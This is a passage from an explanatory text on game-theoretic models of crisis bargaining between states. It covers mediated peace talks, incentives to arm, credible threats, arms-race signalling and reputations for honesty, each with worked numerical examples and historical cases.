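| To a weak side | 20 | 40 |

A strong side that doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from war, so it rejects an even split. Without talks, the best available proposal is a fixed 60–40 division. The side offered 60 accepts whether it is strong or weak. The side offered 40 accepts if it is weak, because it expects only 32 from war, but fights if it is strong, so the risk of war is 40%.

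Now let the two sides meet first and announce, at the same moment, whether they are strong or weak. Their announcements determine what division comes up for agreement and how likely the talks are to collapse into war. (The model needs some random event that both sides can see, to decide whether the talks collapse; a further round of conversation can supply one.) The middle column gives the best equilibrium in which both sides are honest:

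| | Direct talks | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 60–40 | 60–40 three times in four, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 one time in six, otherwise war | 50–50 three times in eight, otherwise war |
| Overall risk of war | 13.3% | 10% |
| Expected payoff of a weak side | 46 | 47 |
| Expected payoff of a strong side | 52.7 | 52 |

A weak side gains nothing by lying about its strength, because honesty and bluffing have the same expected payoff. If it admits to being weak, it gets 50 from a weak rival and 40 from a strong one, for an average of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. If it claims to be strong, it gets 60 from a weak rival. Against a strong rival it gets 50 one time in six and otherwise a war worth 20, which averages 25. Its expected payoff is then 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 46. The claim has no direct effect on payoffs, but it brings a risk of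 war along with the larger share, and war against a strong rival is worse for a pretender than for a side that really is strong. In effect, the two sides use the messages to select which of several equilibria they will play.

Hörner and colleagues show that honest talks of this kind do better than no talks whenever λ is below γ. The argument is weakest when both sides have truthfully declared themselves strong. They then know that an even split would give them 50 each and war only 40, yet five times in six they have to fight. Fighting is an equilibrium because either side can start a war alone. But the two sides would reopen the talks if they could, and that would remove the threat that keeps weak sides honest. In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2009) acknowledge this difficulty and reply that rivals whose talks have just failed seldom sit down again to look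 for a better deal.

### A mediator who passes on less than it hears

The mediator in this model has no troops, money or information of its own. It hears each side's report in private, then either proposes a division or quits, in which case there is war.

The right-hand column of the table gives the mediator's best strategy. When a strong side faces a weak one, the mediator proposes an even split a quarter of the time. A strong side that knew its rival was weak would refuse, because it could get 60 by fighting. But the mediator also proposes an even split in some cases where both sides are strong. A strong side's chance of facing a weak rival and being offered an even split is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, and its chance of facing a strong rival and being offered one is 0.4 × 3/8 = 0.15. So when a strong side is offered an even split, it thinks its rival is equally likely to be weak or strong. War is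 then worth 50 to it, and it is just willing to accept.

A mediator helps because a weak side then has less to fear from honesty and less to gain from exaggeration. The mediator can therefore threaten war less often than would be necessary in direct talks. This slightly benefits weak sides and slightly hurts strong ones. An arbitrator with the power to enforce a settlement could do no better than the mediator.

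When γ is 1 or more, a mediator improves on direct talks only if λ lies between γ/2 and γ. With the numbers above, that means each side is strong with a probability between one third and one half. If strong sides are rarer than that, direct talks do just as well.

When γ is below 1, a mediator always helps, because in direct talks a strong side can gain by pretending to be weak. Suppose war destroys 30 of a prize worth 100 and a strong side beats a weak one 80% of the time. War is then worth 56 to a strong side against a weak rival and 35 against a strong one. Suppose also that direct talks divide the prize 56–44 when one side claims strength and the other weakness. A strong side that pretends to be weak can attack and get 56 if its rival turns out to be weak, or take the 44 and avoid a war worth 35 if its rival is strong. To keep a strong side honest, direct talks have to offer it more than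 56 against a weak rival (about 58 if a fifth of sides are strong), which gives weak sides more reason to exaggerate. The mediator removes this problem by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak sides, so that a side claiming weakness can't tell from the offer whether its rival is weak.

Hörner and colleagues point out, however, that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a mediator over direct talks when the only private information is about resolve, meaning each side's cost of war. A rival's cost does not affect what war is worth to the side receiving a proposal, so hiding that cost does not change what the side will accept.

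Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested the model on human subjects, with a computer as the mediator and its rules announced in advance. In their version, a strong side always beats a weak one. As predicted, subjects were more willing to admit weakness to the mediator than to each other. But subjects with a mediator reached peace no more often than those who talked directly.

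Part of the explanation is that the mediator's proposals are finely balanced. In the example above, a strong side offered an even split is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak sides falsely report strength, a strong side that receives this offer faces a rival slightly more likely to be weak than strong, and fighting becomes the better choice. The subjects rejected such offers less often than this reasoning implies, but often enough to cancel the mediator's advantage. Departing from the best response lowered each subject's payoff only a little, so it is hard to see how experience alone would correct these departures.

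### The incentive to arm before the talks

So far we have assumed that neither side chooses its strength. Meirowitz and colleagues let each side decide beforehand, in secret, whether to pay *k* to become strong. Secret arming can't simply deter war in such a model, because if both sides expected peace whether or not they armed, neither would pay to arm.

Their benchmark without talks differs slightly from the fixed proposal used above. Each side states the share it demands, and there is war if the two demands are incompatible. With the payoffs from the first table, where *p* = 0.75 and θ = 0.8, an armed side expects 52 from the dispute and an unarmed one 46 if 40% of sides arm. If arming costs 6, the difference just covers it, so nobody has a reason to change. War happens only when both sides are armed, so the risk is 16%.

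With direct talks, an armed side expects 52.7, because two armed sides now sometimes settle. An unarmed side still expects 46. Arming is now worth 6.7 and costs 6, so more sides want to arm. No higher share of armed sides is stable, because the gain stays at about 6.7 until half of all sides are armed, and beyond that point everyone accepts an even split, so arming wastes money. In the remaining equilibrium, both sides arm and then fight.

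With a mediator, arming is worth only 5 when 40% of sides are armed. So fewer sides arm, about 36%, and the risk of war falls to 11%. A mediator that cares only about settling the current dispute minimizes the reward for pretending to be strong, which also reduces the reward for becoming strong. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that a mediator with an explicit mandate to discourage arming could do no better if it also had no money of its own and no inside information.

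The result for direct talks holds only under limited conditions. With these numbers, talks cause the harm only if arming costs between 5 and about 6.7. If it costs less than 5, the sides arm and fight even without talks. The sides could also ignore what they hear at the talks, which would bring back the 16% risk. And the catastrophic equilibrium requires two sides to fight over a prize they would rather split, when each knows the other is armed. The more dependable finding is that talks that make disputes safer for the strong also give each side more reason to become strong.

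Meirowitz and colleagues add some evidence from civil wars between 1989 and 2003. Government armies averaged about 274,000 troops when the parties only negotiated directly, and about 124,000 when a mediator was involved. The difference fits the theory, but it could also arise if governments with large armies are more likely to refuse mediation.

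## Why rivals may tell the truth within a single crisis

In the autumn of 1876, Russia privately asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered delicately that it could not promise to stay neutral and did not want to see Austria permanently weakened. It moved no troops, and its wording was too vague for anyone to accuse it of bluffing later. Yet the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, thought the answer had changed the situation, and from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria.

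### Threats that may provoke a reaction

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that Russia believed Germany's answer because giving it was risky. Russia might come to see Germany as hostile and ally with France, which Germany had fought six years earlier. A Germany that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk.

In Fearon's model, A can only give way or refuse. Trager also lets A prepare for war by arming, mobilising or finding allies. B moves first, by threatening or staying silent. A then decides whether to take something B wants to keep, and whether to prepare. Finally, either side can start a war.

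In Trager's numerical example, on a scale of 100, B holds 60 of the prize, and A can take 20 of that. B wins 50% of wars if A is unprepared but only 30% if A has prepared. B's cost of war, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.5 and 61.5. (Trager prints a range equivalent to 15–75, but the percentages in the paper fit only the lower range.) Preparing costs A 20, and a war then costs it another 1.5 to 26.5.

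Suppose B threatens. If A backs down, it keeps 40. If it prepares and fights, it expects 70 − 20 = 50, minus its remaining cost of war. A therefore does better by fighting if its remaining cost is below 10, which is true 34% of the time. Otherwise it backs down, because fighting unprepared would be ruinous.

If B stays silent, A takes the 20 and leaves B with 40. So a B that is unwilling to fight for the 20 will threaten only if

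0.66 × 60 + 0.34 × (30 − *c*) > 40

which means that *c* must be below 28.8. A B with a higher cost stays silent, although the threat is free and A would probably give in to it. The danger is that A will prepare and then attack, and by that point B can't avoid the war by backing down.

The threat is still weak evidence that B would fight. Only Bs with costs below 10 would fight for the 20, and those with costs between 10 and 28.8 are bluffing. After hearing a threat, A puts the chance that B would fight at 31%, up from 14%. That is enough to make A back down 66% of the time, whereas A never backs down when B is silent.

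Trager reports that talk of this kind makes war less likely. In one variant, where A is slightly less likely to be resolute, the risk of war falls from 14% to 4%. But the 4% seems to count only the wars in which B was willing to fight. A resolute A also attacks bluffers, which is why the least resolved Bs stay quiet. If we count those wars too, the risk in that variant is about 17%. In the example above, talk raises the risk slightly, from 14% to 15.5% (the 45.5% chance of a threat multiplied by the 34% chance that A is resolute).

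Some resolute states prefer to say nothing. If the chance that A is resolute rises from 34% to 49%, the most determined Bs would rather attack an unprepared A than warn it, and only Bs with costs between about 9 and 11 make threats. About half of the As attacked without warning would have given way to a threat, so Trager calls such wars "diplomatically avoidable". Trager gives the example of Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A warning would probably have led Iraq to ready its air defences rather than stop building.

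The model depends on A being able to take only a fixed amount. If A's stronger position let it take as much as it liked, A would have no reason to start a war, and Trager acknowledges that threats would then convey nothing unless the sides dislike risk. In practice, a state that makes a threat may lose from A's reaction even without a war, because A will be harder to deal with later if it has armed or found an ally. This explanation fits 1876 better than the fear of a German–Russian war does. Bismarck wrote that even a tacit threat might push the Tsar into harmful alliances. His letter is good evidence that Germany saw a disadvantage in being believed, although it doesn't show that the Russians reasoned the same way.

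### Demands that put a compromise at risk

A speaker can have something to lose even if the listener never retaliates. In 1859, Austria demanded that Piedmont, which was encouraging revolts in Austria's Italian provinces, demobilise its army. Austria rejected a compromise in which it would also pull its troops back from the border, and the British ambassador in Vienna concluded that there was no hope of Austria accepting any such compromise.

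Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, suggests the ambassador inferred that by insisting on its full demand, Austria had given up a good chance of getting something, because Piedmont was much more likely to accept the compromise. In Trager's model, B makes a demand, A decides how much to concede, and B then decides whether to fight. Because B moves last, asking for too much can't force it into a war it doesn't want, but B may end up with nothing.

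Suppose that B can ask for half of the prize or all of it. If B would never fight, it does better to ask for half whenever a demand for everything is less than half as likely to succeed as a demand for half. But if B would rather fight than settle for half, it has little use for the compromise, so it asks for everything. A can therefore learn something about B's willingness to fight from the size of its demand.

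This is possible only if B prefers the compromise to war and a large demand sometimes fails even when A believes it. Neither condition holds under Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it bargaining, in which A never offers B more than A thinks is necessary. Trager's version also explains why states propose compromises that make them look weak. A moderate demand makes B look the same as states that would settle for nothing, but it is more likely to succeed than a large one.

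In February 1991, the United States told Iraq to leave Kuwait City within two days and the rest of Kuwait within seven. Iraq had offered to leave the city in four days and the country in 21. The shorter timetable would have forced Iraq to leave much of its equipment behind, so Iraq was unlikely to accept it. Trager argues that the Iraqis could conclude from this demand that Washington cared about more than getting them out of Kuwait. That inference is reasonable, but Iraq already had plenty of other evidence, and the case doesn't show how much the demand added.

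The main weakness is in the second condition. Trager's central model satisfies it by assuming that, when both sides are at their most resolute, no available settlement is better than war for both. Fearon started from the claim that such a settlement always exists if the prize is divisible. Trager gets similar results when such a settlement exists but the two sides may fail to reach it, though we then need some other explanation for that failure.

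### Private threats and listening third parties

A threat may work better when made in private. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models a crisis between two states, A and B, whose leaders both answer to an audience at home. B chooses whether to threaten A in public or in private, and A then chooses whether to resist. If A gives in to a public threat, its leader loses face.

Suppose A would lose 20 by conceding, another 15 in lost face if it conceded to a public threat, and 50 in a war. A will give in to a private threat if it thinks the chance that B would fight is above 40% (20/50), but it will give in to a public threat only if it puts that chance above 70% (35/50). Going public may make B more convincing, because B would now be embarrassed to back down. But if this raises A's estimate only from 50% to 65%, A will resist the public threat, though it would have given in to a private one.

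This better explains why states make private threats than why anyone believes them, since a weak B can make a private threat as easily as a strong one. As Trager describes an earlier version of Kurizaki's argument, a private threat doesn't make A think B is more likely to fight, though the threat keeps some credibility. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) found that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did during the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. Something else is therefore needed to explain why the private statements had more effect.

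Third parties may be listening too. *War and diplomacy on the world stage* (Wolford 2020) models a state that faces both an enemy and a potential supporter. The state would lose more in a war if the supporter turned against it. It can prevent that by showing restraint, but the same restraint may persuade the enemy that the state won't fight.

Trager's example can show why an audience discourages bluffing. Suppose that other countries punish any B that makes a threat by adding 10 to its cost of war. The inequality becomes 0.66 × 60 + 0.34 × (30 − *c* − 10) > 40, and the highest cost at which B will threaten falls from 28.8 to 18.8. Many of the bluffers drop out. However, Bs with costs below about 5.5 now also prefer to keep quiet and attack without warning. (This assumes that a silent attacker escapes the punishment, which is doubtful.)

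Wolford finds both effects in a different model. A threat of opposition from an outside audience discourages risky bluffs if it raises the cost of war modestly. If it raises the cost a lot, a state may hide that it is willing to fight in order to keep its supporter. According to *War and diplomacy on the world stage*, this can happen even when the state could send a credible signal that would avert the war.

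Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, argues that a third party's promise to support a smaller state can be credible because it emboldens that state. The smaller state may then take risks that pull its protector into a war, so a power that does not intend to fight has reason not to make the promise.

### Choosing among several bargains

Talk can also help the two sides settle on one of several possible agreements. It helps little with this when A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. But suppose each side names its share of a prize of 100 and incompatible demands lead to war, as in Meirowitz and colleagues' benchmark. B should then ask for 60 if it expects A to ask for 40, but only 45 if it expects A to ask for 55. Either split can be an equilibrium, and talk can determine which one the sides choose, as it does in Hörner and colleagues' peace talks.

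In *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power*, Ramsay (2011) models a single crisis in which each state, after talking, can either negotiate or go straight to war. Negotiation can lead to several different bargains. Ramsay shows that under these conditions talk can coordinate what the states do, reveal private information and change the probability of war.

To see why a weak B might not talk tough, suppose that tough words lead to a 60–40 split in B's favour and mild words to a 45–55 split. Each side would win a war with probability 1/2. An A whose cost of war is below 10 would rather fight than accept 40, and 30% of As are like this. All As accept 55. B should therefore talk tough only if

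0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × (50 − *c*) > 45

which means that *c* must be below 40. A B with a higher cost accepts the smaller share to make sure that A negotiates. (These numbers are an illustration, not Ramsay's.)

Tough words need not lead to a 60–40 split. The two sides could just as well settle on 50–50 whatever either of them says, which would make talk useless. Ramsay shows that talk can affect the outcome when bargaining has several equilibria, but not that it will. Diplomatic custom might lead rivals to respond to what the other says, but they would have to share the custom before the crisis began.

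### Admitting what matters less

In Vienna in June 1961, President Kennedy wanted to convince the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States would make no concessions over Berlin. He told Khrushchev that they were not now talking about Laos, which implied that Laos mattered less. Admitting this made his position on Berlin easier to believe.

In Trager's model, B has two demands and privately knows whether it would fight for each. B says which demands are important, A decides which to grant, and B then decides whether to go to war. In the worked example, each side values peace with everything it wants at 50 and war at 20. Losing an unimportant issue lowers either side's payoff by 5, while losing an important one lowers B's by 35 and A's by 15. Each issue is important to each side with probability 0.6.

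If B would fight over the first issue but not the second, it does better by telling the truth. When it does, A always concedes the first issue and keeps the second, which gives B 50 − 5 = 45. If B instead claims that both issues are important, A concedes both 64% of the time. The other 36% of the time, A concedes neither, and B has to fight for the first issue. B's expected payoff from exaggerating is therefore 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 20 = 39.2.

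If B wouldn't fight over either issue, it still lies and claims that both are important, because it can back down if A refuses. This claim gives it an expected payoff of 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 40 = 46.4, compared with 45 if it claims to care about only one. The claim is informative anyway, because it raises A's belief that B would fight for both from 36% to 69%. Trager proves that no equilibrium of this model has every type telling the truth.

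Talk reduces the risk of war here from about 50% to 13%. Without talk, Trager has A concede both issues if neither is important to it, and one issue otherwise. War then breaks out whenever A keeps an issue that is important to B (0.84 × 0.6). With talk, war breaks out only if both issues are important to both sides. The reduction depends on how A breaks a tie, because when only one issue is important to A, it is indifferent between conceding one and conceding both. If it conceded both, the risk without talk would be only 22%.

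The political scientist James Morrow has argued that an offer to trade one issue for another can look like weakness. Trager replies that this belief can sustain itself, because if everyone takes compromise for weakness, nobody offers to compromise and nobody finds out that the belief is wrong. A more serious problem arises when the issues are similar. Trager assumes in the calculation that the importance of one issue is independent of the importance of the other, but a country that gives up one disputed island may reveal that it would also give up the next.

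Rivals may also be unsure which outcome the other wants, as well as how badly it wants it. Bils and Spaniel (2017), in *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, study bargaining when one side doesn't know which policy the other prefers. Suppose countries A and B are deciding when to release water from a shared dam, with dates running from 0 to 100. A prefers 50. B prefers either 20 or 80, and would fight over any date more than 20 away from its favourite. No single proposal satisfies both types of B. But if B tells A which type it is, A can propose 40 to the early type and 60 to the late one. The early type has no reason to pretend to be the late type, since it would then get 60, which it likes less than 40.

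In *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict*, talk can determine whether war occurs, and peace can even become more likely as the costs of war fall. The incentive to tell the truth comes from wanting different things. If A knew that B wanted an early date but not how early, B would again have reason to exaggerate, like Crawford and Sobel's adviser.

### Talking down an arms race

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes crises in which states try to look resolved from those in which they try to show that their goals are compatible. The second kind includes security dilemmas, where even peaceful states can end up arming because they fear each other.

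Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show how far this fear can spread. Each of two sides privately knows its own cost *c* of building new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds pays *c*, and gains a small amount μ if the other doesn't build. A side that doesn't build loses *d* if the other does. Since *d* is larger than any possible *c*, each side wants to build if it is sure the other will.

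Let μ be 0.1 and *d* be 100, with *c* equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 80. Only sides with *c* below 0.1, one in 800, would build whatever the other did. But the small chance of meeting one makes sides with *c* up to about 0.22 build too. That raises the chance of meeting a rival that builds, so sides with *c* up to about 0.38 build as well, and so on until everyone builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if *F*(*c*)*d* is at least *c* for every possible cost, where *F*(*c*) is the probability that a side's cost is *c* or less, then an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium without talk. Here *F*(*c*)*d* is 1.25*c*, so the condition holds.

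Now let the two sides announce "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same moment before they decide. One might expect every side to say "Dove", because every side wants the other to remain unarmed. The equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct is stranger than that. The sides with the lowest costs say "Dove" and so do those with high costs, while a narrow group in between says "Hawk". With the numbers above:

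| Type of side | Cost of building | Share of sides | Says | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 5.0 | 6% | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | 5.0 to 6.4 | 2% | Hawk | Unless the other side also says "Hawk" |
| Normal | Above 6.4 | 92% | Dove | Only if the other side says "Hawk" |

Two "Dove" announcements rule out the fairly tough sides, though they don't show that both sides are peaceful. This stops the spread of fear, because a normal side no longer has to worry about rivals only slightly tougher than itself. About 85% of the time, neither side builds, compared with never when they don't talk.

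A normal side with a cost of 40 expects to lose about 7 if it says "Dove", mostly because it will sometimes trust a very tough rival. If it said "Hawk", it would nearly always end up in an arms race and lose about 39. A very tough side says "Dove" because this gives it the best chance of arming alone. A fairly tough side says "Hawk", even though this usually starts an arms race, because it guarantees that both sides will do the same thing. When two fairly tough sides meet, each learns from the other's announcement that its rival isn't tough enough to build regardless, so both can hold back.

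They have very little reason to be honest, though. A side with a cost of 5.5 expects to lose 5.40 by saying "Hawk" and 5.41 by saying "Dove" and then building. A real government would hardly notice a difference of 0.01 when a side caught unarmed loses 100, yet the equilibrium depends on this group being honest. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that talk won't help if arming or attacking first brings a large advantage, because a side may then want to arm or attack even when it trusts its rival.

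Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their model with historical cases. In 1912 Britain sincerely tried to avoid a naval race with Germany by sounding conciliatory. Hitler also sounded conciliatory in the naval agreement of 1935, but he was insincere. President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms-control talks with it. These cases show that leaders with quite different intentions have used the same conciliatory language, as the model predicts, but they were not chosen to test the model.

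### Doubts about a shared danger

In that model, each side privately knows its own cost of arming, which is unrelated to the other side's. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, consider two sides that are both unsure about something that affects them both, such as whether current military technology favours attack or defence. If it favours attack, each side wants to attack whatever the other does, but if it favours defence, each would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

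Suppose the advantage of defence is a number that is positive when defence is favoured. One side knows the number exactly, and the other has an estimate that may be off by up to 1. A side whose figure is above 1 can be sure that defence is favoured. If its figure is above 2, it can be sure that its rival is sure, and if it is above 3, it can be sure that its rival is sure that it is sure. No figure is high enough to guarantee every step in this chain.

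The missing steps matter if holding back is risky. Suppose a side will hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 75% chance that its rival will too. Sides with very low figures certainly attack. A side with a slightly higher figure thinks its rival's may well be lower, so it attacks too. Each round of this reasoning raises the figure needed for restraint by another 0.5. The rounds never end, so both sides attack even when both are certain that defence is favoured.

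Acharya and Ramsay then allow the sides to talk. They prove that talk makes no difference if only one side can speak and it has a finite number of messages. Talk also makes no difference if each side has two possible messages and attacking a peaceful rival is almost as good as peace. Whatever its own figure is, a side wants its rival to hold back, so it says whatever is most likely to achieve that. Unlike in the arms race, no middle group cares more than the others about matching its rival's action.

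Acharya and Ramsay say their findings don't contradict Baliga and Sjöström's. They show that an exchange of soft words can calm fears about a rival's motives without calming fears about a shared danger. Fey and Ramsay found a similar divide between private costs and private strength. Acharya and Ramsay leave open whether a richer two-way conversation could help, and they find that cooperation becomes possible even without talk if holding back is less risky. They think their model fits the period before the First World War better than the period before the Second.

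### Informative talk that causes conflict

Talk that changes beliefs can also make war more likely. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, a later paper by Baliga and Sjöström, adds an extremist to a similar game. Two leaders, one at home and one abroad, each choose between a hawkish and a peaceful action. The extremist knows how hawkish the home leader is and can send a public message before the two leaders act. The message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoffs, and everyone knows that the extremist wants the home leader to be aggressive.

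The extremist's provocative message truthfully reveals what kind of leader is in power at home. The extremist sends it only when the home leader is what Baliga and Sjöström call a "weak moderate", who would normally choose peace but would turn hawkish out of fear. The foreign leader hears the provocation, expects the home leader to become aggressive, and becomes aggressive in response. The home leader expects this and becomes aggressive too, so the message causes the conflict.

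Even the extremist's silence does harm. Suppose that without an extremist, 30 out of 100 possible home leaders would be hawkish and 70 peaceful, and that 20 of the peaceful ones are weak moderates. If the extremist says nothing, the foreign leader can rule out those 20. The chance of facing a hawk rises from 30% to 37.5% (30 out of 80) before either leader reacts. Both leaders then become more inclined to act aggressively.

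Baliga and Sjöström's main example of a provocation is the Israeli politician Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to start the Second Intifada and derail peace talks. Such a visit is more than cheap talk, but they find that their results still hold when messages are costly. Both leaders would be better off without the extremist. Even the most hawkish home leaders would be, because although they agree with the extremist about what their own side should do, they would rather face a peaceful rival.

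## How repeated crises sustain a reputation for honesty

Rivals that expect to face each other in another crisis each have a reputation for honesty to protect, which is easy to confuse with a reputation for resolve.

Suppose a government says it won't fight for a disputed fishing bank, and then lets its rival take the bank. The government did what it said it would, so nobody has a new reason to doubt its next statement. But some observers may conclude that it is reluctant to fight over anything.

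| The state says | When challenged, it | Reputation for honesty | Reputation for resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We won't fight" | Gives way | Intact | May suffer |
| "We will fight" | Fights | Intact | Improves |
| "We will fight" | Gives way | Damaged | Suffers |
| "We won't fight" | Fights | Damaged | Improves |

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth note in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that scholars and policymakers have mostly worried about the last column. On that view, giving up the fishing bank is a mistake. If honesty matters more, it may be a small sacrifice that keeps later threats believable. Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* that states sometimes concede an issue they might have won by bluffing, because they want others to keep believing them.

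### A record that a state can lose

The theory behind this argument comes from Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, which treats diplomacy as cheap talk in a game that repeats without end. Call the state that holds the disputed thing B and its challenger A. Each dispute goes as follows:

1. Each side privately learns how much it values the issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values are new each time, so a B that cared a great deal about the last issue may care little about this one.
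2. B says whether it would fight.
3. A decides whether to challenge B.
4. If A challenges, B fights or gives way.

B's behaviour depends on two thresholds, *l* and *m*. If B values the issue below *l*, it admits that it won't fight. Between *l* and *m* it bluffs, and above *m* it threatens to fight and means it. If all values are equally likely, A initially thinks that B would fight with probability 1 − *m*. A threat rules out the values below *l*, which raises this probability to (1 − *m*)/(1 − *l*).

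If A challenges a bluff by B, B backs down and everyone can see that its threat was false. A then ignores what B says in the next two disputes before treating B's statements as credible again.

Sartori has since warned, on MIT's *Research & Publications* page, that the article's mathematics contains typos, and refers readers to the appendix of the book. The following numbers are an illustration, not Sartori's. Suppose each side wins half of all wars, and a war costs B 0.4 and A about 0.42. A thinks only about the present dispute, while B counts a gain in the next dispute as worth 0.76 of the same gain now. There is then an equilibrium with *l* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.4:

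| B's value for the issue | Share of disputes | B says | If challenged, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 20% | "We won't fight" | Gives way |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | "We will fight" | Gives way |
| Above 0.4 | 60% | "We will fight" | Fights |

If B threatens to fight, A's estimate that B would fight rises from 60% to 0.6/0.8 = 75%. A then challenges only if it values the issue above 0.5, which happens half the time. If B admits that it won't fight, A always challenges.

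B is tempted to bluff only over issues of middling value. Getting caught costs B 0.2 in later disputes, for reasons explained below. If the issue is worth 0.1, a bluff offers an even chance of keeping 0.1 and an even chance of losing 0.2, so B does better to concede. If the issue is worth 0.3, the same gamble has an expected gain of 0.15 and an expected loss of 0.1, so B bluffs. If the issue is worth 0.5, B would carry out its threat, because war is worth 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15 to it, while backing down would lose it 0.2.

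When A doesn't challenge, B keeps the issue and nobody finds out whether B would have fought. A successful bluff therefore leaves B's reputation intact, so a clean record shows only that nobody has caught B lying. In this example, a quarter of B's threats are bluffs even while A believes B, and half of those bluffs are never discovered.

### When a bluff is worth the risk

The temptation can be summed up in a simplified condition. Let *g* be the value of the issue, *c* the chance that A challenges a threat, and *d* the discount factor, meaning how much B cares about the next dispute relative to this one. Let *w* be what B gains, per dispute, from being believed. A successful bluff keeps *g*. A caught one costs B *w* in each of the next two disputes. Bluffing therefore does not pay if

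(1 − *c*)*g* ≤ *c*(*d* + *d*²)*w*

This simplifies Sartori's model by treating *c* and *w* as fixed. In the full game, both depend on how often B bluffs. In the example above, B averages about 0.205 per dispute when A believes it (allowing for the risk of getting caught) and 0.055 when A doesn't, so *w* is about 0.15. Multiplying this by 0.76 + 0.76² gives the loss of 0.2. Under the condition, B therefore doesn't gain from bluffing over issues worth 0.2 or less, which is the threshold *l*.

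If an issue is worth 0.4 and the chance of a challenge is even, being believed must be worth at least 0.2/(0.5 × 1.71), or about 0.23, per dispute to deter a bluff when *d* = 0.9, and at least 0.53 when *d* = 0.5. The second threshold can't be met if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the average issue is worth only 0.5 and being believed can't gain B more than an issue's full value. A speaker as impatient as *d* = 0.5 will then bluff over an issue worth 0.4.

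The discount factor *d* depends on the time between crises as well as on a government's impatience. A government that discounts the future by only 5% a year but expects a crisis once a decade has a *d* of about 0.6. It would need *w* to be at least 0.42, most of the value of the average issue. A reputation for honesty therefore restrains rivals more when they quarrel every year than when they quarrel once in a generation.

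Success also makes bluffing more tempting, because a speaker whose threats nearly always work has little to fear from lying. If A challenged only a quarter of threats instead of half, then even with *d* = 0.9 the worth of being believed would have to be 0.70, again more than it can be. Knowing that bluffing is tempting, A has a reason to challenge more often, but A cannot deter bluffs without sometimes risking that the threat is real.

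### Why talk can lead to more war

In the illustration, war is more common when A believes B, contrary to what one might expect. War breaks out in 30% of disputes when A believes B and in 18% when A ignores what B says.

When A doesn't believe B's threats, B has no reputation to protect, so it fights only if the issue is worth more than 0.8 to it, and A challenges it 91% of the time. When A does believe B, A challenges only half of B's threats, and wars over issues worth more than 0.8 fall from 18% of all disputes to 10%. But B now also fights over issues worth between 0.4 and 0.8, which it would otherwise have conceded, and these wars add another 20% of all disputes. Each of these additional wars is by itself worse for B than conceding, and B fights them only so that A will believe its next threat.

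The same calculation shows that most of the threat's effect comes from B's concern for its reputation. Without a reputation at stake, A would put the chance that B fights at 20%. After a threat from a B in good standing, A puts it at 75%. The rise from 20% to 60% comes from A's knowledge that B would damage its reputation by backing down, and the remaining rise to 75% comes from what A learns from the threat about the value of the issue.

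In this example B gains about 0.15 per dispute from being believed, while A's average payoff falls from 0.37 to 0.16, so the two together are worse off. Sartori is more optimistic in *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, which describes honest diplomacy as a trade in which states give up what matters less to them and keep what matters more. B makes the same trade in the example by conceding the least valuable fifth of issues without a fight, but the losses from additional wars exceed the gains from the trade. Whether they do depends on how destructive war is and how often A challenges.

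### Reputation without a fixed character

Critics of reputation theories have long pointed out that no two disputes are alike. The political scientist Ted Hopf, for example, argued that when a state retreats in one place, rivals learn little about what it will do elsewhere, where the stakes are different. This is a serious problem for theories about reputation for resolve, which assume that a state's past and present willingness to fight are related.

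In Sartori's model, state B's value for the issue is new in every dispute, so its past retreats don't show how much it wants the present issue. Only whether others have caught B bluffing carries over from one dispute to the next. If B has not been caught, A believes it because B has a reputation for honesty to lose, and A would believe any other state in the same position just as much.

Psychologists would call this a *situational* explanation of B's honesty, because it refers to B's circumstances. A *dispositional* explanation would refer to a lasting trait, such as integrity or toughness. According to Renshon and colleagues, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer argued that reputations form only when observers explain conduct by disposition. Sartori's model is a theoretical counterexample, since its states acquire reputations for honesty without having lasting traits. Mercer may still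 be right about many real observers.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued that a state that backed down last time may be all the more determined not to do so again, so a retreat could predict either another retreat or a fight. A reputation for honesty doesn't require A to decide which. After catching B in a bluff, A stops treating B's threats as evidence, but it need not assume that B will give way. In the example, a disbelieved B still fights over a fifth of issues, but it can't convince A which ones they are.

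(The model leaves out one version of Jervis's point. B's word becomes good again after two disputes whatever it does in the meantime. If fighting restored it sooner, a disbelieved B would fight more often, and A would have to be more careful with it.)

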